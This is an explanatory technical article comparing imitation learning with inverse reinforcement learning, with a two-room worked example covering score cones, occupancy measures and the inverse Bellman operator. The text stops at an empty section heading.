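# Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning: why recovering a reward can be harder than recovering a policy

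## Two things to learn from an expert: what it does and what it wants

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are two ways for a machine to learn from an expert, such as a driver, a helicopter pilot or another program. Both start from demonstrations, which are records of the situations the expert met and the actions it took. Imitation learning produces a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that behaves like the expert, while IRL produces a reward function, a numerical account of what the expert was trying to achieve.

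In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reverse of IRL, a designer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Writing the reward is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could state the weights that trade these aims off against each other. Showing a learner how to drive is much easier, but it doesn't settle whether the learner should copy the driver's actions or infer the driver's weights.

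### The decision problem

The standard model for both tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition dynamics P, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. At each step, the agent in state s picks an action a, receives the reward r(s,a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ². With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

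A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward of starting in s and following π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The action-value function Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and follows π only afterwards:

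Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′).

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state at once, and every finite MDP has at least one that is deterministic. V and Q without a superscript stand here for the values of an optimal policy. They satisfy V(s) = max_a Q(s,a), because an optimal agent takes the best action available, and substituting this into the previous formula gives the Bellman optimality equation:

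Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) max_{a′} Q(s′,a′).

For a given r, P and γ, exactly one table Q solves this equation. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting table converges to Q, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest Q. If two actions tie, it may take either or mix them.

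An action's Q-value is the sum of its immediate reward and the value of the states it leads to. An observer sees only the action the agent chooses based on this sum.

### An expert that does not always choose the same way

An optimal agent of this kind normally takes one action per state with certainty. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward: a small change in r usually changes nothing, and then at some threshold the agent switches action altogether. Real experts are less tidy. A common alternative is the entropy-regularised expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

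E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + λ H(π(·|s_t)) ) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s).

H is the Shannon entropy of the expert's choice of action in state s. It is zero when the expert always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight λ sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth.

The best policy for this objective has a simple form. In each state the expert chooses probabilities π(a|s) to maximise Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) + λ H(π(·|s)), where Q now counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards. Setting the derivatives equal across actions, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The normalising constant turns out to be the value function itself:

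V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

This is the softmax policy. Every action has some positive probability, and better actions have more. Suppose there are two actions, and the Q-value of one is higher by 1. The expert takes the better action about 73% of the time with λ = 1, about 98% with λ = 0.25, and only about 56% with λ = 4. As λ falls towards zero, the softmax expert approaches the ordinary optimal agent.

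This expert's behavior is much more informative about its reward. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so the frequencies of two actions in a state show how far apart their values are, whereas a deterministic expert shows only which value is higher.

### The two problems by input and output

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) both start from an MDP with the reward removed and expert demonstrations added. Cevher (2025) presents the two together in *Imitation Learning*, a lecture from a course at the Swiss institute EPFL. The learner has the expert's states and actions but cannot observe the reward signal, and it may or may not know the transition model. It aims to recover the expert's policy π_E in imitation learning and the latent reward r in IRL.

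The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. This formulation leaves out where an action leads. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) gives the usual statement of IRL. It starts with an MDP whose reward has unknown parameters, a set of state-action paths that show optimal behaviour under the true parameters, and optionally a prior over those parameters. The task is to determine a best estimate of the parameters or a full probability distribution over them. The transition dynamics are given as part of the MDP.

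Demonstrations are finite and can be noisy, so learning a reward from them combines the problem of estimating what the expert does with the problem of working out a reward from that behavior. Cao and colleagues separate the two by supposing that the expert's policy π_E is known exactly and asking what reward follows. This is reasonable when the recording is long enough, because the share of visits to state s in which the expert took action a converges to π_E(a|s), provided the expert keeps returning to s. Any difficulty that remains once π_E is known is not caused by a shortage of data.

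### IRL as a goal and IRL as a method

The terminology obscures the distinction between what an expert does and what it wants, because most surveys classify inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a form of imitation learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into replicating behaviour directly and learning its hidden objectives, and calls the latter IRL. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) likewise treats IRL as one form of learning from demonstration. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) also classes it as a subcategory of imitation learning, though one concerned with "a slightly different question".

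In much of this work, the learner infers a reward in order to obtain a policy. It runs reinforcement learning on the inferred reward and keeps the resulting policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes the aim as recovering a utility function whose near-optimal policy closely mimics the demonstrated behaviour. If the mimicry succeeds, it does not matter for this purpose whether the expert had the same utility function.

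Abbeel and Ng show that a learner can match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, the features might record a collision or a position in the middle lane. A policy's expected discounted reward is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals that the policy accumulates. If the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within ε of the expert's, its performance is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector w of length at most 1, including the true one. Their algorithm guesses a new w in every round, a step they call inverse reinforcement learning. They say that it need not recover the true reward, since the guarantee depends on matching the features.

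Other researchers want the reward for its own sake. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fitted the parameters of a cognitive model to a computer user, using only the time the user took to finish each task. The aim of such work is to learn about the person, so a program that merely took equally long over the same tasks would be a poor substitute. They distinguish imitation, where replicating the behaviour is enough, from IRL, where the interest is in the underlying parameters.

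Recent theory measures imitation and reward recovery separately. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behavioural cloning and IRL as two routes to imitation and evaluates both by the distance between the learner's distribution over trajectories and the expert's. It uses a different measure, the error in the reward's parameters, for whether IRL has also found the right reward. Much of the disagreement about whether IRL is difficult comes from confusing these two measures. It makes sense to compare the goals before the methods, since an algorithm's efficiency means little until we know which outputs count as correct.

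### Where the two problems come from

The inverse problem is the older of the two and began in control engineering. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked for all the performance criteria under which a given control law is optimal, and he answered this for a narrow but important class of systems, with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and a single control variable. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), the next step came thirty years later, when Stephen Boyd and co-authors characterised the general linear-quadratic case using linear matrix inequalities.

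Economists have also tried to infer what people want from what they do. Cao and colleagues trace this research from 1970s work on inferring utilities to Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of dynamic labour demand, and connect it with Robert Lucas's 1976 critique. Lucas argued that people's decision rules are optimal responses to their circumstances, so a pattern fitted to past decisions will shift when policy changes those circumstances. A forecaster predicting behaviour under a new policy therefore needs to know what people want.

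The best-known case is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which modelled how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. In the model, as described in lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, keeping an engine with mileage x costs c(x), and replacing it costs a fixed amount plus c(0), the running cost of an engine with no miles on it. In MDP terms, mileage is the state, keep and replace are the actions, and the reward is the negative of the unknown costs. Rust's "nested fixed point" algorithm tries different cost values, solves the whole dynamic problem for each, and compares the predicted replacements with Zurcher's.

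Rust also allowed for considerations that Zurcher could see but the analyst could not. If these follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice in such models, Zurcher's decisions have exactly the same softmax form, from the analyst's perspective, as those of the entropy-regularised expert. The same formula can therefore describe an expert who values randomness or one who has reasons the observer cannot see. *Rust (1987) Part 1*, a set of present-day course notes, uses "dynamic discrete choice model" and "inverse reinforcement learning model" as two names for the same thing.

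Direct imitation had its early successes in the same years. In the late 1980s ALVINN, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. The network had an input layer of 30 by 32 units, one hidden layer of five units, and 30 outputs, according to Osa and colleagues. In 1992 Claude Sammut and co-authors applied cloning to a flight simulator.

Russell (1998) introduced the inverse problem to machine learning under its present name in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The problem is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in an MDP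 and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. It already identified the large size of that set as a key issue. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng used the inverse problem as a tool for imitation, and "IRL" has since referred both to recovering a reward and to imitating an expert by doing so.

### A two-state example

A very small MDP can show most of the differences between the two problems. It has two states, 1 and 2, two actions, a and b, and a discount factor γ = 0.5. The expert takes b in state 1 and a in state 2. There are two versions of the world, with different dynamics. In world P, action a keeps the agent where it is and b moves it to the other state. In world P′, the effects of a and b are swapped.

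| State and action | Next state in world P | Next state in world P′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, a | 1 | 2 |
| 1, b (expert's choice) | 2 | 1 |
| 2, a (expert's choice) | 2 | 1 |
| 2, b | 1 | 2 |

An imagined building has two rooms, each with the same two buttons, but the wires are crossed in one of two worlds, P and P′. The expert presses the same buttons in both worlds. It ends up in room 2 and stays there in P, but ends up in room 1 in P′.

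For imitation, the answer is a table with one button per state, b in state 1 and a in state 2. For IRL, it is a table of four rewards, r(1,a), r(1,b), r(2,a) and r(2,b), that make pressing those buttons optimal.

### What "harder" could mean

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski call IRL in general "a more complex problem" than imitation, mainly because the data do not uniquely determine the parameters. In a survey of IRL, Arora and Doshi (2018) list other difficulties, including the accuracy of the inference, its reliance on prior knowledge and the growth of computation with problem size. A method that solves one of these problems may not help with the others. Four of them matter for the comparison with imitation.

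IRL may need more inputs than behavioural cloning. Cevher's overview of methods lists only recorded demonstrations as a requirement for behavioural cloning, but adds access to the environment for IRL. Demonstrations do not always reveal how the environment works. In world P, the deterministic expert never presses a in room 1, so no recording of it, however long, shows where that button leads. A softmax expert eventually tries every action. If it also visits every state repeatedly during the recording, the observer can estimate P by counting transitions, as Cao and colleagues note.

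IRL may also have no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it formally solves the problem but provides no information about the expert. It doesn't help with imitation either, because a learner that optimises it may do anything.

Cloning fits a predictor once, whereas the classical IRL algorithms repeatedly propose a reward, solve a reinforcement learning problem to see what behaviour it produces, and adjust the reward. Cevher singles out this inner loop as computationally demanding, and Rust's nested procedure has the same structure. The loop is a feature of these particular algorithms, and a better one might avoid it without narrowing the range of rewards that explain the expert's behaviour.

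Finally, IRL may need more demonstrations or more samples of the environment to reach a given accuracy. Cevher lists poor sample complexity among its weaknesses. The amount of data needed depends largely on how accuracy is measured, because bringing a learner's behaviour close to the expert's may take a different number of demonstrations than bringing its reward close to the true one. If several rewards fit the expert's policy perfectly, no number of demonstrations of that policy in the same environment can distinguish them.

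## Which policies count as a correct imitation

Imitation also has a set of correct answers, which can contain more than one policy. The size of this set is easiest to see when the learner knows π_E exactly, so lack of data is not a factor.

### Matching the expert's actions

Let A_E(s) be the set of actions that the expert takes with positive probability in state s. A loose standard of imitation accepts every policy that keeps to this set in every state:

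π(a|s) = 0 for every action a outside A_E(s).

Under a strict standard, only π = π_E is correct. The two standards agree when the expert is deterministic but differ when the expert randomises, and the right choice then depends on why the expert does so.

In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire describe an optimal expert who tosses a coin between two actions in every state. A deterministic copy disagrees with this expert at least half the time. But an optimal expert can only mix actions that are both optimal, so a copy that always picks one of the two is also optimal. It is therefore sensible here to judge the copy by how much reward it earns rather than by how often it matches the expert's actions.

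The loose test is a poor standard for an expert who makes mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the expert to follow any policy, optimal or not. Suppose a driver brakes at red lights 99 times in 100 and accelerates once. A policy that always accelerates at red lights passes the loose test. Only π_E itself counts as a correct imitation of this driver, because the frequencies matter. The same is true of the entropy-regularised expert, whose frequencies reflect how much better one action is than another.

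Neither standard accepts an average of the expert's actions. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) gives the example of a driver who swerves left around a tree in half the recordings and right in the other half. A learner that averages these actions hits the tree. In a simulated drone flight through a forest, the expert had shown many ways of avoiding trees. The learner was trained with DAgger, an algorithm that collects the expert's actions for situations the learner has reached. It was trained to match the mean of those actions and learned to fly straight into the first tree it encountered.

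Both standards impose a separate condition for each state. If two policies pass, so does any policy that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest. Checking a policy doesn't require knowing which state an action leads to.

### The same set, written as scores

Many algorithms work with a score function q instead of a policy. This is a table with one number for each state and action, and the learner takes the action with the highest number in its current state. For a deterministic expert, a correct table satisfies

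q(s, π_E(s)) ≥ q(s,a) for every state s and every action a.

With |S| states and |A| actions, this gives |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities, since the expert's action isn't compared with itself. Each inequality compares two numbers from the same state, and none involves the transition dynamics P or the discount factor γ.

The tables that satisfy these inequalities form a convex cone, meaning that adding two of them together, or multiplying one by a non-negative number, always gives another. The proof takes one line. If q₁ and q₂ are correct and α and β are non-negative, then

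αq₁(s, π_E(s)) + βq₂(s, π_E(s)) ≥ αq₁(s,a) + βq₂(s,a).

The imitation also stays correct if we add a number h(s) to every score in state s, even if that number differs from state to state. Both sides of each inequality change by the same amount, so the top action stays the same, as it must.

This is a weak requirement. If we draw a table's entries independently from one continuous distribution, the expert's action has the largest entry in a given state with probability 1/|A|, so the whole table is correct with probability (1/|A|)^|S|. This probability is tiny for a large problem, but the correct tables still form a region with as many dimensions as the table has entries.

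A table of scores is correct if it gives the expert's action the highest score in each state, so the scores need not predict reward. The optimal action-value function Q of any reward that explains the expert is one such table, since an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) links the two problems through a one-to-one map from scores to rewards, which depends on the transition probabilities P.

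The inequalities are weak, so a table of zeros satisfies them all and allows any policy. This table is the imitation counterpart of the zero reward. Unlike that reward, it is easy to exclude without knowing the environment, by requiring the expert's action to score strictly higher than every other action in every state. Multiplying a table by a positive number preserves these strict inequalities.

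For a softmax expert, the score set is smaller. If the learner also converts its scores into probabilities proportional to exp(q(s,a)/λ), the result equals π_E exactly when

q(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s) + h(s)

for some number h(s) in each state. The freedom to add a number per state remains, but the freedom to rescale has gone, because rescaling changes how strongly the learner favours the top action. P and γ are absent from this condition too.

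### The two rooms again

In the two-state example, the expert presses b in room 1 and a in room 2. The four scores have to satisfy two inequalities:

q(1,b) ≥ q(1,a)

q(2,a) ≥ q(2,b).

If q(1,a) = 1, q(1,b) = 2, q(2,a) = 4 and q(2,b) = 1, both inequalities hold, since 2 ≥ 1 and 4 ≥ 1. Adding 10 to both scores in room 1 gives 11 and 12, so the learner still presses b there, but adding 10 to q(1,a) alone makes it press a, the wrong button.

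The check did not involve the wiring, so the table gives the expert's buttons in both P and P′.

### Imitation as classification

Under the imitation conditions, a correct policy is a classifier that labels every state with the expert's action. Foster and colleagues describe the most basic form of behavioural cloning as picking the policy whose actions differ from the expert's on the smallest share of recorded steps.

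The number of disagreements with the expert is awkward to minimise because it jumps when an action changes and stays flat otherwise. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2016), in *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data*, write that minimising it directly is unrealistic and that practitioners use convex substitutes.

One such substitute is the large-margin loss, which Ratliff and co-authors had applied to imitation in 2007. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, write it for N recorded pairs of a state s_i and an expert action a_i as

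J(q) = (1/N) Σ_i [ max_a { q(s_i,a) + l(s_i,a_i,a) } − q(s_i,a_i) ].

The margin function l is never negative. In their 2016 experiments, Piot and colleagues set it to 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. Each term therefore adds 1 to the score of every action except the expert's. If the expert's action still has the highest score, or ties for it, the term is zero. Otherwise, the term equals the difference between the highest of these scores and the score of the expert's action.

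Suppose the recording has one visit to each room. For the table above, room 1 contributes max{1 + 1, 2} − 2 = 0 and room 2 contributes max{4, 1 + 1} − 4 = 0, so J(q) = 0. A table of zeros contributes max{1, 0} − 0 = 1 in each room, so J(q) = 1. Without the margin, the table of zeros would also score a perfect 0.

The size of the margin is arbitrary if the learner can choose any table of scores. The solution set is a cone, so any table that gives the expert's action the strictly highest score will meet a margin of 1 when multiplied by a large enough number. The margin matters more when the scores come from a restricted formula that must also cover new states, and Piot and colleagues report that a nonzero margin improves generalisation.

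J(q) is convex because each term is a maximum of linear functions of q minus another linear function. The method is simple and fast, and it doesn't require solving any MDPs. But it ignores the order of the recorded pairs, which shows which state followed which, so shuffling them would not change J(q) for any q. Piot and colleagues consider this a drawback, so they add a penalty on the reward implied by the scores to account for the dynamics.

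Behavioural cloning more often uses a likelihood loss. In Cevher's formulation, the learner chooses the policy that maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. Let n(s,a) be the number of times the expert took action a in state s. Grouping the pairs by state turns the sum into

Σ_s Σ_a n(s,a) log π(a|s).

Each state has its own term, so a learner free to choose any probabilities can maximise each term separately. It does this by setting π(a|s) = n(s,a) / Σ_{a′} n(s,a′), the observed frequency with which the expert took action a in state s, and again does not need P.

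The two losses suit different experts. Imagine a state in which the expert chooses a 70% of the time and b 30% of the time, and let d be the score of a minus the score of b. The average large-margin loss is

0.7 max(0, 1 − d) + 0.3 max(0, 1 + d),

which is smallest at d = 1. It is smallest at d = 1 for a 51% majority and for a 99% majority as well, so the learned scores reveal which action the expert prefers and nothing about how often. The likelihood loss, applied to softmax probabilities, is smallest at d = λ log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85λ, which reproduces the 70%. The large-margin loss fits the loose standard of imitation and the likelihood loss fits the strict one.

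With a deterministic expert, no finite table of scores minimises the likelihood loss, because multiplying a strictly correct table by a larger number always brings the softmax probabilities closer to 0 and 1. For the two-room table with λ = 1, the average of −log π(a|s) over one visit to each room is about 0.18. Doubling every score lowers the average to about 0.06 without changing which button scores highest in each room.

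### Matching where the expert goes

So far we have compared actions state by state. This is one of three kinds of comparison that Swamy uses to sort imitation algorithms. Offline algorithms, such as behavioural cloning, compare the learner's actions with the expert's in states the expert visited. Online algorithms compare whole trajectories, and interactive algorithms compare actions in states the learner reaches. Online and interactive algorithms both need access to the environment or an accurate simulator, which suggests that P matters to them.

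The usual tool for comparing trajectories is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it as

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the probabilities come from starting in a state drawn from a distribution p₀ and following π under P. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Some researchers leave it out and count discounted visits instead.

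A table ρ of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one equation per state:

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′).

The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting in s or by arriving from some state s′ through some action a′. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) calls these equations, together with the requirement that ρ be non-negative, the "Bellman flow constraints". Both P and γ appear in the equations.

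Syed and colleagues also prove that the policy can be computed from the table, as π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s,a′). In a state that the agent never reaches, this ratio is 0/0, so policies that differ only in such states share an occupancy measure. Syed and colleagues, like Ho and Ermon (2016) in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treat the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures as one-to-one, which holds only if such differences are ignored.

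Now suppose the expert starts in room 1 and γ = 0.5. In world P it presses b, moves to room 2, and presses a there forever. The first step has weight 0.5, and all later steps together have weight 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, so ρ(1,b) = 0.5 and ρ(2,a) = 0.5. These values satisfy the flow constraint for room 2. Since the expert never starts there, ρ(2,a) must equal γ times the total inflow to the room, which is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, ρ(1,b) would be 0.1 and ρ(2,a) would be 0.9.

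In world P′, the same policy presses b and stays in room 1. Its occupancy measure is ρ(1,b) = 1 and zero everywhere else. No policy can produce the 0.5/0.5 table from world P in P′, because the table breaks the flow constraint for room 1, whose left side would be 0.5 and whose right side would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

A learner in P′ could still try to divide its time between the rooms as the expert did in P. It would have to press a in room 1 and b in room 2, the opposite of what the expert pressed in each room. In P, a learner that copies the expert's actions also matches how the expert divides its time, but in P′ it can't do both.

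The set of correct imitators within a single world also depends on P. In P, the expert visits both rooms, so no other policy has the same occupancy measure. In P′, any policy that presses b in room 1 has the expert's occupancy measure, whatever it would do in room 2.

Much of IRL aims to match the expert's occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon proved that if a learner infers a reward of unrestricted form and then runs entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on it, the final policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. They used this result to build an adversarial method that skips inferring an explicit reward. So when a learner uses IRL to imitate an expert, the standard for a correct imitation depends on P, whether or not the inferred reward is correct.

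### Matching how well the expert does

Expected reward is looser still. A policy's expected discounted reward depends on its behaviour only through its occupancy measure:

E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ] = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a).

Syed and colleagues ask the learner only to do at least as well as the expert by this measure, and they note that the resulting policy can be very different from the expert's. Like Abbeel and Ng, they assume that r is a weighted sum of known functions, here called basic rewards, but they also require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. A learner that does at least as well as the expert on every basic reward therefore does at least as well on r, whatever the weights are. If there is only one basic reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, and if there is one for each state-action pair, the scores on the basic rewards are the occupancy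 measure. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching also depends on P, since feature totals are weighted sums of occupancies.

Suppose the reward is 1 for every step that begins in room 2 and 0 otherwise. Starting from room 1 in world P, the expert earns 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, the most any policy can earn. In P′, the expert never leaves room 1 and earns nothing, so any policy does at least as well. The following policies pass each standard when starting from room 1.

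| Standard | Passing policies in world P | Passing policies in world P′ |
|---|---|---|
| Same action in every state | b in room 1, a in room 2 | b in room 1, a in room 2 |
| Same occupancy measure | b in room 1, a in room 2 | b in room 1, anything in room 2 |
| At least the expert's reward | b in room 1, a in room 2 | every policy |

Only the standard in the first row, matching actions in every state, does not depend on the dynamics P. The claim that imitation ignores the dynamics is therefore false for the other two standards.

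### When the learner cannot match every state

Even cloning can depend on P if no available policy copies the expert everywhere. Suppose the learner must press the same button in both rooms. A recording of 100 steps that starts from room 1 in world P has one press of b, followed by 99 of a, so the learner makes the fewest mistakes by always pressing a. In P′ the recording has 100 presses of b, so the best choice is always b. The expert's policy is the same in both worlds, but the dynamics determine how often each state comes up, and therefore how much an error in that state counts.

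Theoretical work on cloning often assumes that the learner's class of policies includes the expert's, as Foster and colleagues do for most of their analysis. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) questions this assumption for human experts, whose behaviour may change over time, be irrational, or depend on information missing from the recorded state. Where the assumption fails, the class may contain no correct imitation, and the policy that cloning selects depends on how often the expert visited each state.

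### States the expert never visits

A recording imposes conditions only on the scores for states it contains. In world P′, an expert that starts in room 1 never enters room 2, so the data require q(1,b) ≥ q(1,a) but don't constrain q(2,a) or q(2,b). The learner can assign any values to those two scores without changing the large-margin loss or the likelihood. Cevher notes more generally that cloning guarantees closeness to the expert only on the states that the expert's policy visits.

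The lack of demonstrations in states the expert never visited is harmless if the learner starts where the expert started, in the same environment, and copies the expert perfectly in the visited states, because it then never reaches the unvisited ones. It becomes a problem when the learner starts somewhere else, when the dynamics change, or when a small error takes the learner off the expert's path, where it can make more errors. An ordinary classifier's errors don't lead it to unfamiliar inputs, because its answers do not affect which inputs come next.

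In practice, the form of the learner's policy determines what it does in states the demonstrations don't cover. A neural network or a set of classification trees gives similar answers in states with similar descriptions. This is often reasonable, but two states with similar descriptions may require different actions. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a program that clones a very talented Go player and reaches a losing position unlike any in its training data. The cloned policy can only choose a move based on how the position resembles others, whereas a learner with an inferred reward could find out by trial and error how to win from there.

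Matching occupancy measures exactly treats unvisited states more crudely. Ho and Ermon point out that with a finite recording from a large environment, most of the expert's estimated occupancies are exactly zero. An exact match would therefore force the learner to avoid every state-action pair missing from the recording, including those the expert would have visited in a longer one.

The direct remedy is to ask the expert. DAgger runs the learner, records the expert's choice in each state the learner reached, adds these state-action pairs to the data and trains again. Each answer supplies a missing condition, but the expert must be available, which Piot and colleagues consider too strong a requirement for some real applications.

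## How transition dynamics enter the set of rewards

Suppose the learner has a complete and correct table of scores, in which the expert's action scores highest in every state. The learner can reproduce the expert's behaviour from this table, but the scores are not yet a reward. The transition dynamics enter through the formula that converts the scores into a reward.

### From scores to a reward

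In the Bellman optimality equation, moving the discounted value of the next state to the other side leaves the reward alone:

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) max_{a′} q(s′,a′).

The inverse Bellman operator maps q to r, written B(q) = r below. It treats the score q(s,a) as the total value of taking action a in state s, and subtracts the part that comes from the next state to get the immediate reward. Piot and colleagues call this calculation simple once Q is known, and *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* uses the same formula under the name "reversed Bellman equation".

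In the two-room example, the scores 1, 2, 4 and 1 led to the expert's button choices in both worlds. With γ = 0.5 and highest scores of 2 in room 1 and 4 in room 2, the rewards are as follows.

| State and action | Score | Reward in world P | Reward in world P′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a | 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 |
| 1, b (expert's choice) | 2 | 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 | 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| 2, a (expert's choice) | 4 | 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 |
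| 2, b | 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 |

The reward for world P is 2 for pressing a in room 2 and 0 for anything else. An agent that starts in room 2 and keeps pressing a collects 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, which matches the score of that button. In room 1, the expert's b earns no immediate reward but leads to room 2, so its total is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which also matches its score.

Crossing the wires changes every reward by 1, because each button then leads to a room whose best score is 2 higher or 2 lower, and the discount factor of 0.5 halves that difference. The rewards also depend on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the same scores in world P give rewards of −0.8, −1.6, 0.4 and −0.8. With γ = 0, the agent ignores the future, so P drops out of the formula and each reward equals its score.

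### Why each reward has exactly one table of scores

The operator B would be of limited use if two score tables could give the same reward, or if some rewards came from no table at all. Neither can happen when γ is less than 1. The proof goes through the forward calculation, which takes a reward r and a table q and returns a new table:

T_r(q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) max_{a′} q(s′,a′).

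If the entries of two tables q₁ and q₂ differ by at most D, then their highest scores in any state also differ by at most D. If a* is the top action in q₁ at state s′, then q₁(s′,a*) ≤ q₂(s′,a*) + D, which is at most the highest score in q₂ at s′ plus D. The same argument works with the tables swapped.

Now apply T_r to both tables and subtract. The rewards cancel, which leaves

T_r(q₁)(s,a) − T_r(q₂)(s,a) = γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) [ max_{a′} q₁(s′,a′) − max_{a′} q₂(s′,a′) ].

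Each bracket is between −D and D, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the new tables differ by at most γD. A map that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor is a contraction.

If T_r leaves both q₁ and q₂ unchanged, then D ≤ γD, which is possible only if D = 0. So T_r has at most one fixed point. It also has at least one, because applying T_r repeatedly to any starting table produces smaller and smaller changes, and the resulting tables converge to one that T_r leaves unchanged.

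Moving the discounted part of T_r(q) = q to the other side gives B(q) = r. Each r has exactly one q that satisfies the first equation, so the same q is the only solution to the second. This q is the optimal action-value function of r.

We can watch the contraction at work by starting from zeros in world P with the rewards 0, 0, 2 and 0.

| Pass | (1,a) | (1,b) | (2,a) | (2,b) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
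| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The entries approach 1, 2, 4 and 1, and the error halves on every pass because γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the error is guaranteed to fall by only 1% per pass. The inverse problem of going from scores to a reward is easier in this respect, because B processes each entry only once. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that takes at most about 10 million multiplications.

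B also less than doubles numerical errors. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a study of how language models' policies respond to changes in their rewards, gives the standard bound for the forward direction, from rewards to action-values. If two rewards differ by at most ε in every entry, their optimal action-values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε with γ = 0.99. In B's direction, an error of at most ε in every action-value changes the reward by at most (1 + γ)ε, or 1.99ε, because the action-value itself contributes up to ε and the discounted next value up to γε. An observer who knew P and had accurate estimates of the expert's true action-values could therefore recover the expert's reward accurately too.

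### The feasible reward set as the image of the imitation set

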